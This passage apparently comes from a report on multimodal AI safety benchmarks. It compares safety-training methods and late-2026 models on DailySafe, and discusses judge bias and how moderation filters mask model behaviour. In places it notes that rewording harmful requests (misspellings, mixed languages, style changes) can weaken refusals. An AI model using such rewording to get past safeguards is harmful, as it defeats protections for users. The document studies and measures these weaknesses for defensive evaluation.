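| None | 2.9% | 3.9% | 6.2% | 8.4% |
| VLGuard (safety training) | 1.9% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Think in Safety (training with reasoning) | 7.9% | 6.2% | 7.7% | 6.0% |
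| EchoSafe (lessons from earlier cases, no training) | 7.9% | 7.7% | 13.0% | 10.4% |

Think in Safety, a training method from Lou and colleagues, raised two other models' scores on the SIUO benchmark by about 50 points. On *DailySafe*, it added 5 points for one model and 1.5 for the other. VLGuard made both models less safe and almost useless. The comparison is harsh because these small models may be unable to follow a danger across several messages. Neither reached 10% even when human-written descriptions replaced the pictures. *DailySafe* also changes the type of danger, which is a bigger step than rewording a familiar request.

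### Models of late 2026

*DailySafe* tests some of the newest multimodal models. In one experiment, Deng and colleagues merged each conversation's user messages and pictures into a single message, keeping their order and facts. This tests whether models stay steady when a conversation's format changes, which is related to rewording, though *DailySafe* does not reword harmful requests.

| Model | Safe conversations | Change after merging, in points |
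|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92.7% | +0.2 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.5% | −2.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.9% | +5.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.7% | +5.6 |
| Kimi-K3 | 72.0% | −1.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70.8% | +6.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.0% | +1.0 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 45.8% | −9.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 41.0% | −9.4 |

GPT-6 Sol scored 11 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 12 points higher than Gemini 3.5 Flash. The two safest models' scores changed little when the researchers merged the messages, while the MiMo and DeepSeek models lost almost 10 points. Newer and stronger models therefore look steadier here, though not in every case. Claude Sonnet 5's score changed by only one point, but the model missed the danger in nearly half the conversations.

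Each figure is an average of three runs that often differed by a few points, so the smaller changes could be chance. Merging also removes the model's opportunity to warn the user early, so it changes more than form. The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, also had the highest score. People checked 300 of the conversations, but using a judge from a developer with no model in the test would remove the doubt about favouritism.

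Difficulty in reading pictures still explains some of the failures. When human-written descriptions replaced the pictures, 14 of the 16 models became safer. MiMo-V2.6-Pro improved by 30.6 points, while GPT-6 Sol's score stayed the same. Some of the improvement may come from the descriptions pointing out the detail that matters, as in the earlier comparisons of pictures with text.

The most recent results on rewording harmful requests come from text-only tests. On SORRY-Bench, changing the writing style made recent GPT and Claude models only slightly more likely to comply. Gemini 3's multimodal results, however, still showed a clear gap between languages. Neither result shows whether GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash would keep refusing a harmful request about a picture if a user misspelt it, mixed languages or added a cue to reason.

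Tests of commercial models also measure any moderation filter in front of them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores on *AIR-BENCH Live* because a moderation filter blocked every harmful prompt before it reached them. On SORRY-Bench, the same two models complied with about a fifth of the requests in their original wording. The two benchmarks use different requests, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the perfect scores don't measure whether the models themselves recognised the harm. The model might refuse a reworded request that gets past the filter, or the filter might block one that the model would have helped with. A tester who records only the final outcome therefore cannot tell whether the filter or the model has become steadier.
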